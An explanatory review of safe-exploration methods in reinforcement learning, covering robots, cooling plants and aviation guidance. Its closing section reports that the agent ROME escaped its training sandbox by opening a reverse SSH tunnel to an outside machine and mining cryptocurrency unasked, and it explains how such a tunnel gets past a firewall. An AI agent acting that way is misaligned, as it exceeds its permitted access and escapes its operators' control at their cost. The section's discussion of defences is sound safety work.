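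Balaji and colleagues found that GR00T, an NVIDIA model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements, finished tasks far more often than it finished them without damage. It opened a microwave door in 92% of trials but did so without damage in only 4%, and it turned on a stove in 88% of trials but without damage in only 8%. (The paper states 30 trials per task, but all its published percentages are multiples of four, which fits 25 better.) A benchmark that counted only collisions with marked obstacles would have missed much of this damage. However, these figures cover only the finished policy, not the damage done while it learned.

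### Handing over before the budget runs out

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts from a safe but cautious backup policy, which engineers can train on recorded data or in an imperfect simulator. Its algorithm, SOOPER, lets the learner act as long as the backup policy could still take over and finish the trial within the cost budget.

Before each action, the computer adds the cost so far to a forecast of the cost still to come. The learner's action aₜ goes ahead if

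Cₜ + γᵗ Q(sₜ, aₜ) < d,

where Cₜ is the discounted cost up to now and d is the budget. Otherwise the backup policy chooses the action. The forecast Q assumes that the machine takes the learner's action once and then follows the backup policy for the rest of the trial:

Q(s, a) = E[Σ γᵏ (c(sₖ, aₖ) + λu(sₖ, aₖ))].

Here u measures how uncertain the learned model is about the result of an action, and λ sets the weight given to this uncertainty. The forecast is pessimistic because it counts uncertainty as cost.

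Suppose the budget is 10, γ is 0.99 and the car has incurred a discounted cost of 4 after 50 steps. The learner proposes an action with a forecast cost of 8. Since 0.99⁵⁰ is about 0.605, the sum is 4 + 0.605 × 8 = 8.84, and the action goes ahead. An action with a forecast of 12 brings the sum to 11.26, so the backup policy takes over. The learner can take more actions as the model improves. If 7 of those 12 units came from uncertainty, for example, more data might lower the forecast to 8, and the same action would then pass.

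Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every trial during learning. Because the guarantee covers expected cost, the actual cost of a single trial can still exceed the budget. Discounting also makes later harm count for less. With γ at 0.99 and 60 commands a second, a crash after five seconds counts about a twentieth as much as a crash at the start.

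The proof needs several assumptions:

- The noise is Gaussian.
- The system's behavior, the reward and the cost have known Lipschitz constants.
- The system's behavior also has a known bound on its norm, the kind of bound that Fiedler and colleagues argue nobody knows how to obtain.
- The backup policy meets the limit under every model that is consistent with the engineers' prior knowledge.

The proof also requires a very large λ. With γ at 0.99, six state variables, a largest cost of 1 per step and the confidence factor β set to 1, the published formula adds about 340 to the forecast for a step on which the model's uncertainty equals the noise. A policy that incurred the largest cost on every step forever would have a discounted total of only 100. With this λ, the backup policy would stay in control until the model's uncertainty was far below the noise. The experiments estimate uncertainty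 from how much the members of an ensemble of neural networks disagree, so the results show how well the handover rule works in practice but do not confirm that the proof's assumptions hold.

### Planning between trials

An exact forecast would require searching for the worst model that fits the data, which is intractable. Adding the uncertainty penalty to the cost avoids this search, so the computer can learn Q between trials with the same standard methods it would use to predict reward.

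The computer also trains the learner's policy between trials, inside the learned model. A simulated trial ends when the handover rule would call the backup policy, and the learner receives a low estimate of the reward the backup policy would have earned from there. This encourages the learner to find routes that earn more without triggering a handover, and a bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages it to explore. Because the simulated problem has no separate constraint, ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms can solve it.

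During a trial, the computer evaluates the policy and looks up one value of Q, then does one multiplication, one addition and one comparison. SOOPER can avoid the search a predictive filter makes at every step because its backup policy is fixed in advance and its safety guarantee covers only an average.

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks in which the backup policy came from a simulator with the wrong dynamics. They estimated cost from batches of 128 trials, repeated each experiment with five random seeds and recorded the largest average cost at any point in training. This measure is stricter than the cost rate because low costs in one period cannot offset high costs in another. SOOPER stayed within the budget on all five tasks and, on each one, improved on the backup policy at least as much as any other method that stayed within the budget. The other methods tested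 included a Lagrangian method and SAILR, an earlier algorithm that also ends trials when a backup policy intervenes.

SOOPER also stayed within the budget when the backup policy was trained on 2 million recorded steps, and when the controller for a simulated pole on a cart received only three small grayscale images at a time.

The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a target behind three tires. The car received 60 commands a second, which left 16.7 milliseconds for each, and both its motors and the motion-tracking system responded with a delay. Over five repetitions, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward of the backup policy, and the measured cost stayed within the budget. The check was evidently fast enough for this car. The result is better evidence than a simulation because the delays were real, but it covers only one car and one course.

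### Forecasting failures on a robot arm

*Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) counts failures that require human intervention, including broken objects, objects out of reach and damage to the robot arm. For example, an arm that knocks a ball off the table cannot continue until somebody fetches it.

Their method begins with demonstrations of three kinds. Successful demonstrations train the policy for the task, and demonstrations of escapes from near-failures train a recovery policy. A neural network learns from successes and failures to predict what will happen over the next few steps. During training on the robot, this network simulates the task policy for H steps before each action and calculates

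C_H = p₀ + γp₁ + γ²p₂ + … + γᴴp_H,

where pᵢ is the predicted chance of a failure i steps ahead. If the result exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy chooses the action. For example, with γ at 0.9 and predicted chances of 0, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2, the sum is about 0.195, so a threshold of 0.1 would trigger recovery. Only the task policy continues to learn. The recovery policy and the prediction network stay fixed because failures on the robot supply too little data to retrain them.

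Li and colleagues tested the method on a Franka Panda arm with three tasks, each with 50 training trials:

- pushing an object to a target behind a wall without hitting the wall, as if the object were fragile,
- pushing an object past a decorative flower that a person kept moving,
- kicking a ball towards a target on uneven turf without letting it cross the boundary.

Failures fell by 73.1% on average compared with the baseline, Uni-O4, which fine-tunes a policy learned from demonstrations in the same way but has no failure prediction or recovery.

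Li and colleagues describe the 73.1% drop on their project page as a drop in failures that required intervention, but the chart in their paper counts failed state-action pairs, so it is not entirely clear which quantity the figure refers to. At about five commands a second, a ball that stayed out of bounds for two seconds could count as ten failed pairs, so the number of times a person had to step in may have fallen by a different amount.

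The count also excludes failures during the demonstrations, when an operator steered the arm into the kinds of failure it was likely to meet in order to train the prediction network. The three kinds of demonstration together took 30 to 60 minutes per task. This approach is worthwhile when the failure is a dented box, because the operator can use harmless substitutes for the real objects, but it does not help with failures that must never happen.

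Li and colleagues also report that performance rose by 11.3%. Based on their table of scores, this figure is their method's average improvement over its own starting point. The baseline improved by 15.0% by the same calculation, though it started from lower scores.

| Task | Baseline before and after training | Failure-Aware RL before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Push behind a wall | 343 → 369 | 350 → 364 |
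| Push past a moving flower | 263 → 308 | 321 → 385 |
| Soccer | 513 → 616 | 579 → 639 |

Failure-Aware RL finished ahead on two of the three tasks. Scores varied too much between trials for the differences in soccer and the wall task to mean much. Still, the results suggest that avoiding failures did not hinder learning much.

### A reduction without a guarantee

Simulation allowed much longer training. Over a million steps on each of four simulated tasks, the method had 43.6% fewer failed trials on average than Uni-O4. The table shows how many failed trials remained and what happened when Li and colleagues replaced parts of the method.

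| Simulated task | Full method | Simpler failure predictor | Planning instead of a recovery policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push within a boundary | 951 | 1,251 | 1,112 |
| Soccer within a boundary | 879 | 1,687 | 2,023 |
| Push a fragile object | 3,393 | 4,234 | 3,753 |
| Push past a vase | 1,915 | 2,175 | 2,229 |

At five commands a second, a million steps would take about 56 hours. The robot would fail roughly every three and a half minutes on the first task (951 failures) and about once a minute on the third (3,393 failures), so it would need a full-time attendant.

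Li and colleagues prove that replacing risky actions with recovery actions improves the policy faster, provided that the recovery policy is usually safe and that safe actions also tend to earn more reward. Their theorem does not limit the number of failures, so the 73.1% reduction is only an observation from three tasks, measured against one baseline. If the baseline broke 100 cups, the same reduction would still leave about 27 broken. The network also learned from particular kinds of failure and is not guaranteed to recognize others.

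Planning an escape during the trial takes more computation than running a recovery policy trained beforehand, yet the last column of the table shows that it led to more failures on every task, although the difference on the vase task was small compared with the variation between runs. Li and colleagues attribute the recovery policy's advantage to the recovery demonstrations, which contain maneuvers that would be hard for a planner to find.

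They do not report how long the safety check takes. The arm's control period of about 200 milliseconds leaves far more time for the check than the race car's 16.7 milliseconds. Without a measured time, readers cannot tell whether the method would work on a faster machine.

The published comparison with other safe learning methods is weaker because it covers only reward and does not show whether those methods had more or fewer failures than Failure-Aware RL. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the same starting policy with CPO, a Lagrangian method and P3O. On the first simulated task, these methods scored 95 to 421, against 4,594 for Failure-Aware RL.

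### Constraints from known geometry

Engineers know where an air hockey table's edges are and how a robot arm's joints move the mallet, so the rule that the mallet must stay on the table doesn't have to be learned from failures. ATACOM, a safety layer from robotics, uses this knowledge to convert every command from the learner into a safe one. It requires a formula for each constraint and a model of how commands change the robot's state.

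The method allows free movement along a boundary and slows movement towards it. In the simplest case, a robot that directly controls its speed drives straight at a wall a distance μ away. The safety layer then multiplies the commanded speed by

α / √(1 + α²), with α = exp(βμ) − 1,

if it uses directions of unit length. With β at 2 per meter, the robot keeps 99% of its commanded speed at a distance of 1 meter, 22% at 10 centimeters and 2% at 1 centimeter.

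The original version applies the same factor when the robot backs away. At 1 centimeter from the wall, a command to retreat at 1 meter a second produces a speed of only 2 centimeters a second, so the learner wastes time near the boundary. Magliano, Liu and colleagues fixed this problem in July 2026 in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their extension, ATACOM-DC, checks whether a command would bring the robot closer to each constraint and ignores the constraints the robot would move away from. They argue that the original method's guarantee still holds if the model and the constraints are exact.

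Magliano and colleagues ran each main experiment 15 times, all in simulation. A seven-jointed arm and a simpler flat arm played air hockey, and a drone followed a target around a pillar. Violations stayed close to zero throughout training, although the extension sometimes caused more than the original in the earliest stage. The learner improved faster and usually performed better by the end. On the drone task and one version of the flat air hockey task, an unconstrained learner performed better, but its final policy still broke the constraints.

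They measure cost as the depth of each violation, added up over all steps. A mallet that crosses a line by 1 millimeter for 100 steps therefore counts the same as one that crosses it by 10 centimeters for one step. The seven-jointed arm's few violations came with faster movements. Magliano and colleagues attribute these violations to a model that leaves out the motors' torque and the low-level controller.

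The safety layer needs only matrix operations and no optimization, so Magliano and colleagues describe it as computationally light, but they report no run times. They mention that the original ATACOM was used to fine-tune air hockey policies on a real robot, but they have not yet tested the extension on one.

### Deciding on safety before the trial starts

The remaining two methods do not check individual actions. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, from May 2026, draws many possible models of the system and chooses a policy whose expected cost stays within a tightened limit in each. If at least one model is close enough to the real system, the policy is safe there too. The policy must also pass through states that are uncertain enough to be informative, a requirement that replaces the usual bonus for exploring. Learning ends when no safe policy meets this requirement.

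The proof requires an enormous number of models. According to the published formula, the number must be at least

ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−n(B²/2 + φ))),

where n is the number of state variables, B the bound on the norm, δ the permitted chance of error and φ a term that grows as the required accuracy increases. Even with φ at zero, four state variables, B = 2 and δ = 0.05 give about 9,000 models. With B = 3, the number rises to nearly 200 million. The paper reports that far fewer are enough in practice. All this work happens between trials.

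In simulation, the method stayed within the limit on two swing-up tasks over five repetitions and came close to the best possible reward. When the constraint applied only to the average model, the learner violated it on both tasks. The method also ran on a race car at 60 commands a second, with three repetitions. It improved on the starting policy and stayed within the limit, which applied to the kinetic energy lost in collisions. A version that used the average estimate lost more energy. A collision at half the speed loses roughly a quarter of the energy, so a limit above zero allows gentle bumps.

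Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, go further and never let the learner choose the actions during data collection. A separate policy, which they assume stays within a safe set, collects all the data. It doesn't have to be good at the task, but it must vary its actions enough to provide something to learn from. The learner then estimates the value of each action and derives a better policy, with a penalty for straying from the one that collected the data. The resulting probability of each action is proportional to

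π_b(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a) / λ),

where π_b is the data-collecting policy, slightly smoothed so that no action has a probability of zero.

The penalty matters because the learner has never seen a disaster and may overestimate an untried action. Suppose the data-collecting policy chooses a familiar action with probability 0.99 and an untried one with probability 0.01, and the learner estimates their values at 2 and 3. Ordinary Q-learning would pick the untried action. With λ at 1, the new policy picks it only 2.7% of the time, but with λ at 0.1, more than 99% of the time. The penalty therefore makes unfamiliar actions less likely without ruling them out, and the safety of the final policy depends on the value of λ.

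Lim and colleagues tested the method on a 16-square grid called FrozenLake and on balancing a pole on a cart, with five repetitions. They report success rates and the largest angle of the pole but no count of violations. They acknowledge that in practice the method allows a small probability of unsafe states. The method reached the best possible score when the cart had a few fixed actions. When the cart had a continuous range of actions and the data-collecting policy was learned from recordings, the result was safe but performed poorly.

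The table compares the five methods. Their counts of violations are not comparable with one another because each measures something different.

| Method | Safety work before each action | Violations during learning | Final performance | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOOPER | One value lookup | Average cost within the budget, in simulation and on a car | About twice the backup policy's reward on the car | Ran at 60 commands a second |
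| Failure-Aware RL | Short forecast by a neural network | 73.1% fewer than the baseline on a robot arm | 11.3% above its own starting point on the arm | Check not timed, ran at about 5 commands a second |
| ATACOM-DC | Matrix operations | Close to zero, in simulation only | Usually better than the original ATACOM | Not reported |
| Sampling-based safe learning | None | Average cost within the limit, in simulation and on a car | Near the best possible in simulation, above the starting policy on the car | Ran at 60 commands a second |
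| Safe-support Q-learning | None | Not counted | From the best possible score to poor, depending on the data | None in the main text |

None of these methods solves an optimization problem in the control loop. Most of the heavy computation happens between trials or before training. In exchange, SOOPER and the sampling-based method limit only an average cost, and ATACOM requires formulas for the constraints. Failure-Aware RL has no safety guarantee, and safe-support Q-learning assumes that a safe way to collect data is already known.

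### What a few trials can establish

If each trial has the same, independent chance p of failing, the probability that a robot completes n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest failure rate still plausible after such a run, at the usual 95% confidence level.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
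| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

At one minute per trial, 30,000 trials would take a robot about three weeks of continuous operation. None of the robot experiments described here ran nearly that many. The 50 trials per task in the Failure-Aware RL experiment could not have ruled out a failure rate of one in twenty even if every trial had succeeded. CoLSafe's trials on a real arm had no failures, but they have the same limitation.

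The calculation is even less reliable for a learner, because its policy changes during training. Fifty trials may involve a dozen policies, each with its own chance of failing. Later policies may try things that earlier ones never did, so a lack of violations early in training is weak evidence that later policies will be safe. Repeating training with more random seeds helps, but three or five repetitions will probably miss a failure that occurs with one seed in a hundred.

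Small experiments can still detect large differences. Balaji and colleagues trained two policies from demonstrations in simulation and ran each on a real arm 20 times, ten times to shelve a box and ten to pour water. The policy trained without damage information behaved unsafely in 75% of trials, and the one whose training data excluded damaging demonstrations did so in 15%. Chance is very unlikely to explain this gap, so the experiment supports the claim that the second policy is safer. It doesn't establish how safe that policy is, because 3 unsafe trials out of 20 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 38%.

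Simulation can supply the missing trials, and it lets researchers run an unsafe baseline that would wreck a real machine. But it can reveal only the failures that its designers included. The damage model of Balaji and colleagues depends on thresholds that people set by hand for each object. Only one of its two simulators can represent heat and liquids, so no number of trials in the other would show water damage.

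Because ATACOM has a safety proof based on a model of the arm, an engineer can measure how far the real arm departs from that model, which takes far fewer trials than waiting for a one-in-10,000 collision. A learned failure predictor has no comparable quantity to measure, so the engineer has to estimate the failure rate directly.

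## Where systems in service do their exploring

A company that sells walking robots cannot test every new policy in 30,000 trials on hardware, and its customers do not want robots that fall over while they learn. Companies usually avoid both problems by letting the robot explore only in a simulator and then installing a fixed policy. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues (2024) graded published systems from level 0 (tested only in simulation) to level 5 (part of a commercial product). The more mature systems, which had worked under real operating conditions, often used policies trained in a simulator without further training on the robot. Successful learning on the real machine was much rarer. The robot makers ANYbotics, Swiss-Mile and Boston Dynamics have reported using reinforcement learning in controlling their four-legged robots.

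### Training on many simulated machines

A policy trained in a single simulation learns that simulation's errors along with the task. Suppose a wheeled robot learns to stop in front of a wall from 2 meters a second in a simulator that sets the friction coefficient between tires and floor at 0.8. The robot learns that it can start braking 0.26 meters from the wall. On a real floor with a coefficient of 0.4, it needs 0.51 meters, so it hits the wall.

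Engineers therefore vary the simulator's physics, a technique called domain randomization. At the start of each simulated trial, the computer draws new values for properties such as friction, mass and motor strength from ranges that the engineers expect to contain the true values. If ξ stands for one such set of values, training looks for the policy that maximizes

E_ξ[E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)]],

the average reward over all the simulated machines. If the friction coefficient varies between 0.3 and 0.9 and a collision costs enough reward, the robot learns to brake at 0.68 meters. This is enough on any floor in the range, including the real one, whose exact friction nobody had to measure. Tang and colleagues describe research that also varied the shape of the robot's body, which produced policies for four-legged robots that had not been part of the training.

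Braking at 0.68 meters is overcautious on the best floor, where 0.23 would be enough. To avoid this, engineers often train in two stages. First, a "teacher" policy learns with access to the true friction, which the simulator can supply. A "student" policy then learns to imitate the teacher using only a real robot's current and recent readings, so it must infer the friction from signs such as slipping wheels. On the real robot, the student can adapt to a wet floor without changing its network or trying uncertain actions in order to learn.

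There is a strong argument against letting a walking robot explore on hardware. Falls in a simulator do no damage, so training there needs no safety filter. The finished policy is fixed, so engineers can test it for as long as they like and measure its computing time on the robot's own processor. If it is inadequate, they can train another. Tang and colleagues mention a method that trains a usable flight controller for a small drone in 18 seconds.

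### What the simulator leaves out

If somebody spills oil and the friction coefficient drops to 0.1, the robot needs 2.04 meters to stop. A policy that handles every floor with a coefficient between 0.3 and 0.9 may still hit the wall. Domain randomization helps only with the properties that engineers thought to vary, and only within the ranges they chose. Training also maximizes average reward, so a policy can do badly on a rare combination of properties if that improves its reward on the others.

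Walking on firm ground is relatively easy to simulate. Tang and colleagues say that adequate simulators are lacking for handling varied objects in unstructured places, for flying very light drones and for physical contact with people. They found few real successes in city driving, where most systems had been tested only in simulation or in strictly confined field trials.

Machines also change after delivery, as joints wear and sensors drift. Engineers can sometimes adapt a controller to such changes without exploration. For a racing drone that reached the level of human champions, engineers used real flight data to model how the drone differed from the simulator, added the differences to the simulator and trained there. But recordings of a fixed policy contain only the actions it chose. If a controller has always run a pump at the same speed, its records contain no information about what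 another speed would do, and finding out requires trying one.

In their survey, Tang and colleagues report that most areas of robotics still lack mechanisms for exploring safely. Four-legged robots have improved their walking on hardware, but mostly in limited laboratory conditions. In one driving experiment, a car learned to follow a lane on the road while a safety driver took over whenever necessary. Its reward was the distance it covered before the driver intervened. Human supervision of this kind was the only substitute for automatic protection that the survey found.

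### Learning on a cooling plant in use

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes in unusual detail a controller that explored on equipment in service. The controller, BCOOLER, ran the cooling plants of a university campus and of a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. In each three-month experiment, it alternated daily with the existing rule-based controller. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the other building.

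BCOOLER makes a decision every five minutes. It relies on ten neural networks, which predict the energy use over the next 15 minutes and the highest or lowest value of 24 sensor readings that have limits. For each decision, the computer

1. lists up to 100,000 combinations of settings that obey 59 fixed rules about permitted actions,
2. discards every combination for which μ + σ > u, where μ is the average prediction for a sensor, σ the disagreement among the ten networks and u the upper limit,
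3. and chooses one of the remaining combinations.

Suppose the cooling water must not exceed 45°F (about 7°C) and the networks predict a maximum of 44.4°F. The combination passes if their predictions differ by 0.5 degrees, but the computer discards it if they differ by 0.8.

In 95% of decisions, BCOOLER chooses the combination of settings with the lowest predicted energy use after adding a penalty for disagreement among its networks. In the other 5%, it subtracts the disagreement instead and chooses at random, favoring combinations that look promising but uncertain. It makes 288 decisions a day, so about 14 are exploratory. These must pass the same safety test as the others, but the test relies on the networks' predictions, which can be wrong.

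The designers left some decisions out of the learner's hands, as this selection from one of the plants shows.

| Decision | Who makes it | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Water temperature at each chiller | Learner | 40 to 52°F |
| Cooling tower temperature | Learner | 40 to 100°F |
| Condenser water flow | Learner | 700 to 5,400 gallons a minute |
| Number of condenser water pumps | Learner | 1 to 3 |
| Number of chillers running | Fixed rules | No switching on and off more than once in two hours |
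| Order in which chillers start | Outside BCOOLER's control | Can change only every few weeks |

The learner controls settings whose effects appear within minutes. To switch off a chiller safely, it would have to predict whether the remaining chillers could meet demand for the next two hours, so Luo and colleagues wrote rules for that decision. This confines exploration to actions that the plant can quickly reverse.

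The rule-based controller took over automatically if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or found no permissible action. The developers and Trane Technologies, which provided the building management system, could also switch BCOOLER off. Trane then had to switch it back on by hand. BCOOLER broke some sensor limits, at a rate Luo and colleagues describe as comparable to the rule-based controller's. Some of the limits were too tight for either controller. Luo and colleagues mention no equipment damage or injuries.

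BCOOLER was in control for roughly 90 days across the two sites and made about 1,300 exploratory decisions. By the calculation in the previous section, 1,300 harmless decisions are still compatible with a harm rate of 0.23% per decision, or about one harmful exploration per building per month. The true rate is probably far lower, because the engineers knew the equipment well and kept the settings within familiar ranges, but 1,300 trials are too few to establish that on their own.

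### What exploration added, and what the safety limits cost

Luo and colleagues started with less than a year of records from the rule-based controller. The controller had repeated the same settings so often that the networks learned to predict energy use from the weather and other conditions rather than the settings. They eventually trained only on BCOOLER's data, although they had about ten times as much from the old controller. They could not run a separate experiment to measure how much this helped.

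The plants also changed over the months. Dirt and mineral deposits reduce a chiller's efficiency, and cleaning suddenly restores it. BCOOLER adapted to some sensor errors as well. One chiller's thermometer read 2 degrees higher than the sensor in the shared pipe, so BCOOLER learned to set that chiller to 47 degrees. This was harmless because the 45-degree limit applied to the pipe sensor's reading. If the pipe sensor had drifted, the same behavior would have kept its reading within the limit while letting the water get too warm.

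Luo and colleagues list computing time among their main difficulties. The system made decisions five minutes apart, but had to make each one within a minute of receiving fresh readings. Even with only four values for each continuous setting, the 12 settings allow about 10 million combinations, and all ten networks have to evaluate each one. A single network that outputs an action directly would have been much faster, but Luo and colleagues found it too difficult to make such a network respect all the limits. They therefore kept the search and shortened it by removing forbidden combinations early and drawing a random sample if more than 100,000 remained.

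The safety constraints thus made computation a problem even in a slow system, but the consequences were mild. A shorter search may miss the most economical setting, but it still excludes unsafe ones. The daily retraining has no deadline within the control loop, and a late decision would hardly matter because the plant's rule-based controller can take over at any time.

### Data centers and a distillation column

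Google's data centers are a better-known example, but there is less public evidence about them. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) describes a reinforcement learning system that reads thousands of sensors every five minutes and picks the cooling settings with the lowest predicted energy use within safety limits. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as a confirmed case of reinforcement learning, because the controller might only predict and optimize, without learning from its own trials. Luo and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google, call BCOOLER's core algorithm similar to the one in the data centers. This makes the 2024 description more plausible, but does not show how much the data-center system explored.

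Yokogawa (2022), a supplier of industrial control equipment, and the owner of a chemical plant in Japan announced that a reinforcement learning controller had run a distillation column there for 35 days, controlling valves that staff had previously adjusted by hand. Automation World's *Artificial Intelligence Autonomously Controls JSR Chemical Plant* reports that the run lasted 840 hours, from January 17 to February 21, 2022. The plant formally adopted the controller after almost a year of operation (Yokogawa, 2023).

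This is good evidence that a plant operator came to trust such a controller. It doesn't show that the controller explored while running the column, because a policy that had finished learning before it was deployed could have achieved the same result.

### Aviation rules assume a finished model

Aviation regulators have so far concentrated on models that finish learning before they enter service. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) explains that the European guidance and a related draft industry standard address supervised models, which are trained offline on labeled examples. Engineers train and verify the model, then implement it on the aircraft's computer and demonstrate that the implementation preserves the trained model's behavior. Learning in flight would change the model after they had verified it.

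The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued guidance in March 2024 that left reinforcement learning to a later edition. It also said it would not at first accept machine learning in the most safety-critical components, because there was not yet a way to demonstrate compliance. In June 2026, EASA published a draft that adds reinforcement learning and covers operations in which the human user is remote or absent. It accepted comments until August 12.

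Adding reinforcement learning does not in itself allow exploration in flight. An autopilot could learn by trial and error in a simulator and then stay fixed, like the walking robots' policies. In a September 2026 conference paper, EASA suggested that authorities ask applicants how they would detect declining performance, changes in the data and unexpected behavior after deployment. Those questions also apply to a fixed model, because its surroundings can change.

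### A software agent that got out of its sandbox

Software agents are language models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer, and they also learn by trial and error. Their equivalent of the simulator is the sandbox, an isolated environment where they can delete files or crash programs without affecting anything else. *Let It Flow*, a technical report from Alibaba, describes what happened when this isolation failed during the training of an agent called ROME.

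According to *Let It Flow* (2025), a firewall reported a burst of security violations from the team's training servers early one morning. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach internal networks and some like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration error or an intruder. But the violations kept recurring, and the team found that the firewall's timestamps matched training episodes in which the agent was running code. They confirmed from the logs that the agent had started the activity itself.

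In one case, the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel to an outside address. Firewalls mainly block incoming connections, but in a reverse tunnel the inside machine makes the connection, and the outside machine can then send commands through it. The agent also used the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency. It had not been asked to do either, and neither was necessary to complete its tasks. The report lists the harms as diverted computing capacity, higher costs, and exposure to legal and reputational damage.

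The matching timestamps and logs are fairly strong evidence that the agent's commands caused the traffic. Why the agent issued them is less certain. The team attributes the behavior to side effects of optimizing a tool-using agent, but describes no experiment that would distinguish this from, for example, imitation of similar commands in the model's earlier training data. In either case, the argument that exploration in simulation is harmless depends on the simulation being sealed, and a sandbox with a network connection lets exploration reach real machines.

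The team responded by building training tasks with hidden security traps and training the agent on examples that avoided them. This makes harmful commands less likely but doesn't block them. A filter could instead check each command before it runs, and the command-line program that ROME works with already supports such checks. A command can safely wait for a check, whereas a falling robot needs an immediate response. If a 300-second episode contains 30 commands, a half-second check on each adds 15 seconds, or 5%. Deciding which commands to block is harder, because programmers also use SSH tunnels for legitimate work.

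### Why the public record contains few failures

Companies have more reason to announce a successful deployment than to describe one they abandoned. Suppose that 100 plants let a controller learn on live equipment and 20 of them stop after it causes damage. If half of the 80 successful plants publish their results and none of the 20 do, the public record will consist of 40 cases without any damage, and readers won't be able to tell from it that any plant had an accident.

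The robotics literature has a similar bias. Tang and colleagues selected work that had achieved at least some success on real robots, and they had to grade it from the developers' own descriptions, many of which covered a single real-world trial. Yokogawa sells the controller described in its announcements.

Published cases can still show what is possible. The cooling experiments show that a controller can explore on working equipment for months if its actions are quickly reversible and a proven controller is ready to take over. ROME's training shows that a learning agent can do harm that nobody asked for. Neither case provides a rate that would apply elsewhere. *Let It Flow* does not state in how many episodes the agent misbehaved, so even a developer with an identical training setup could not use the report to estimate how often to expect misbehavior.
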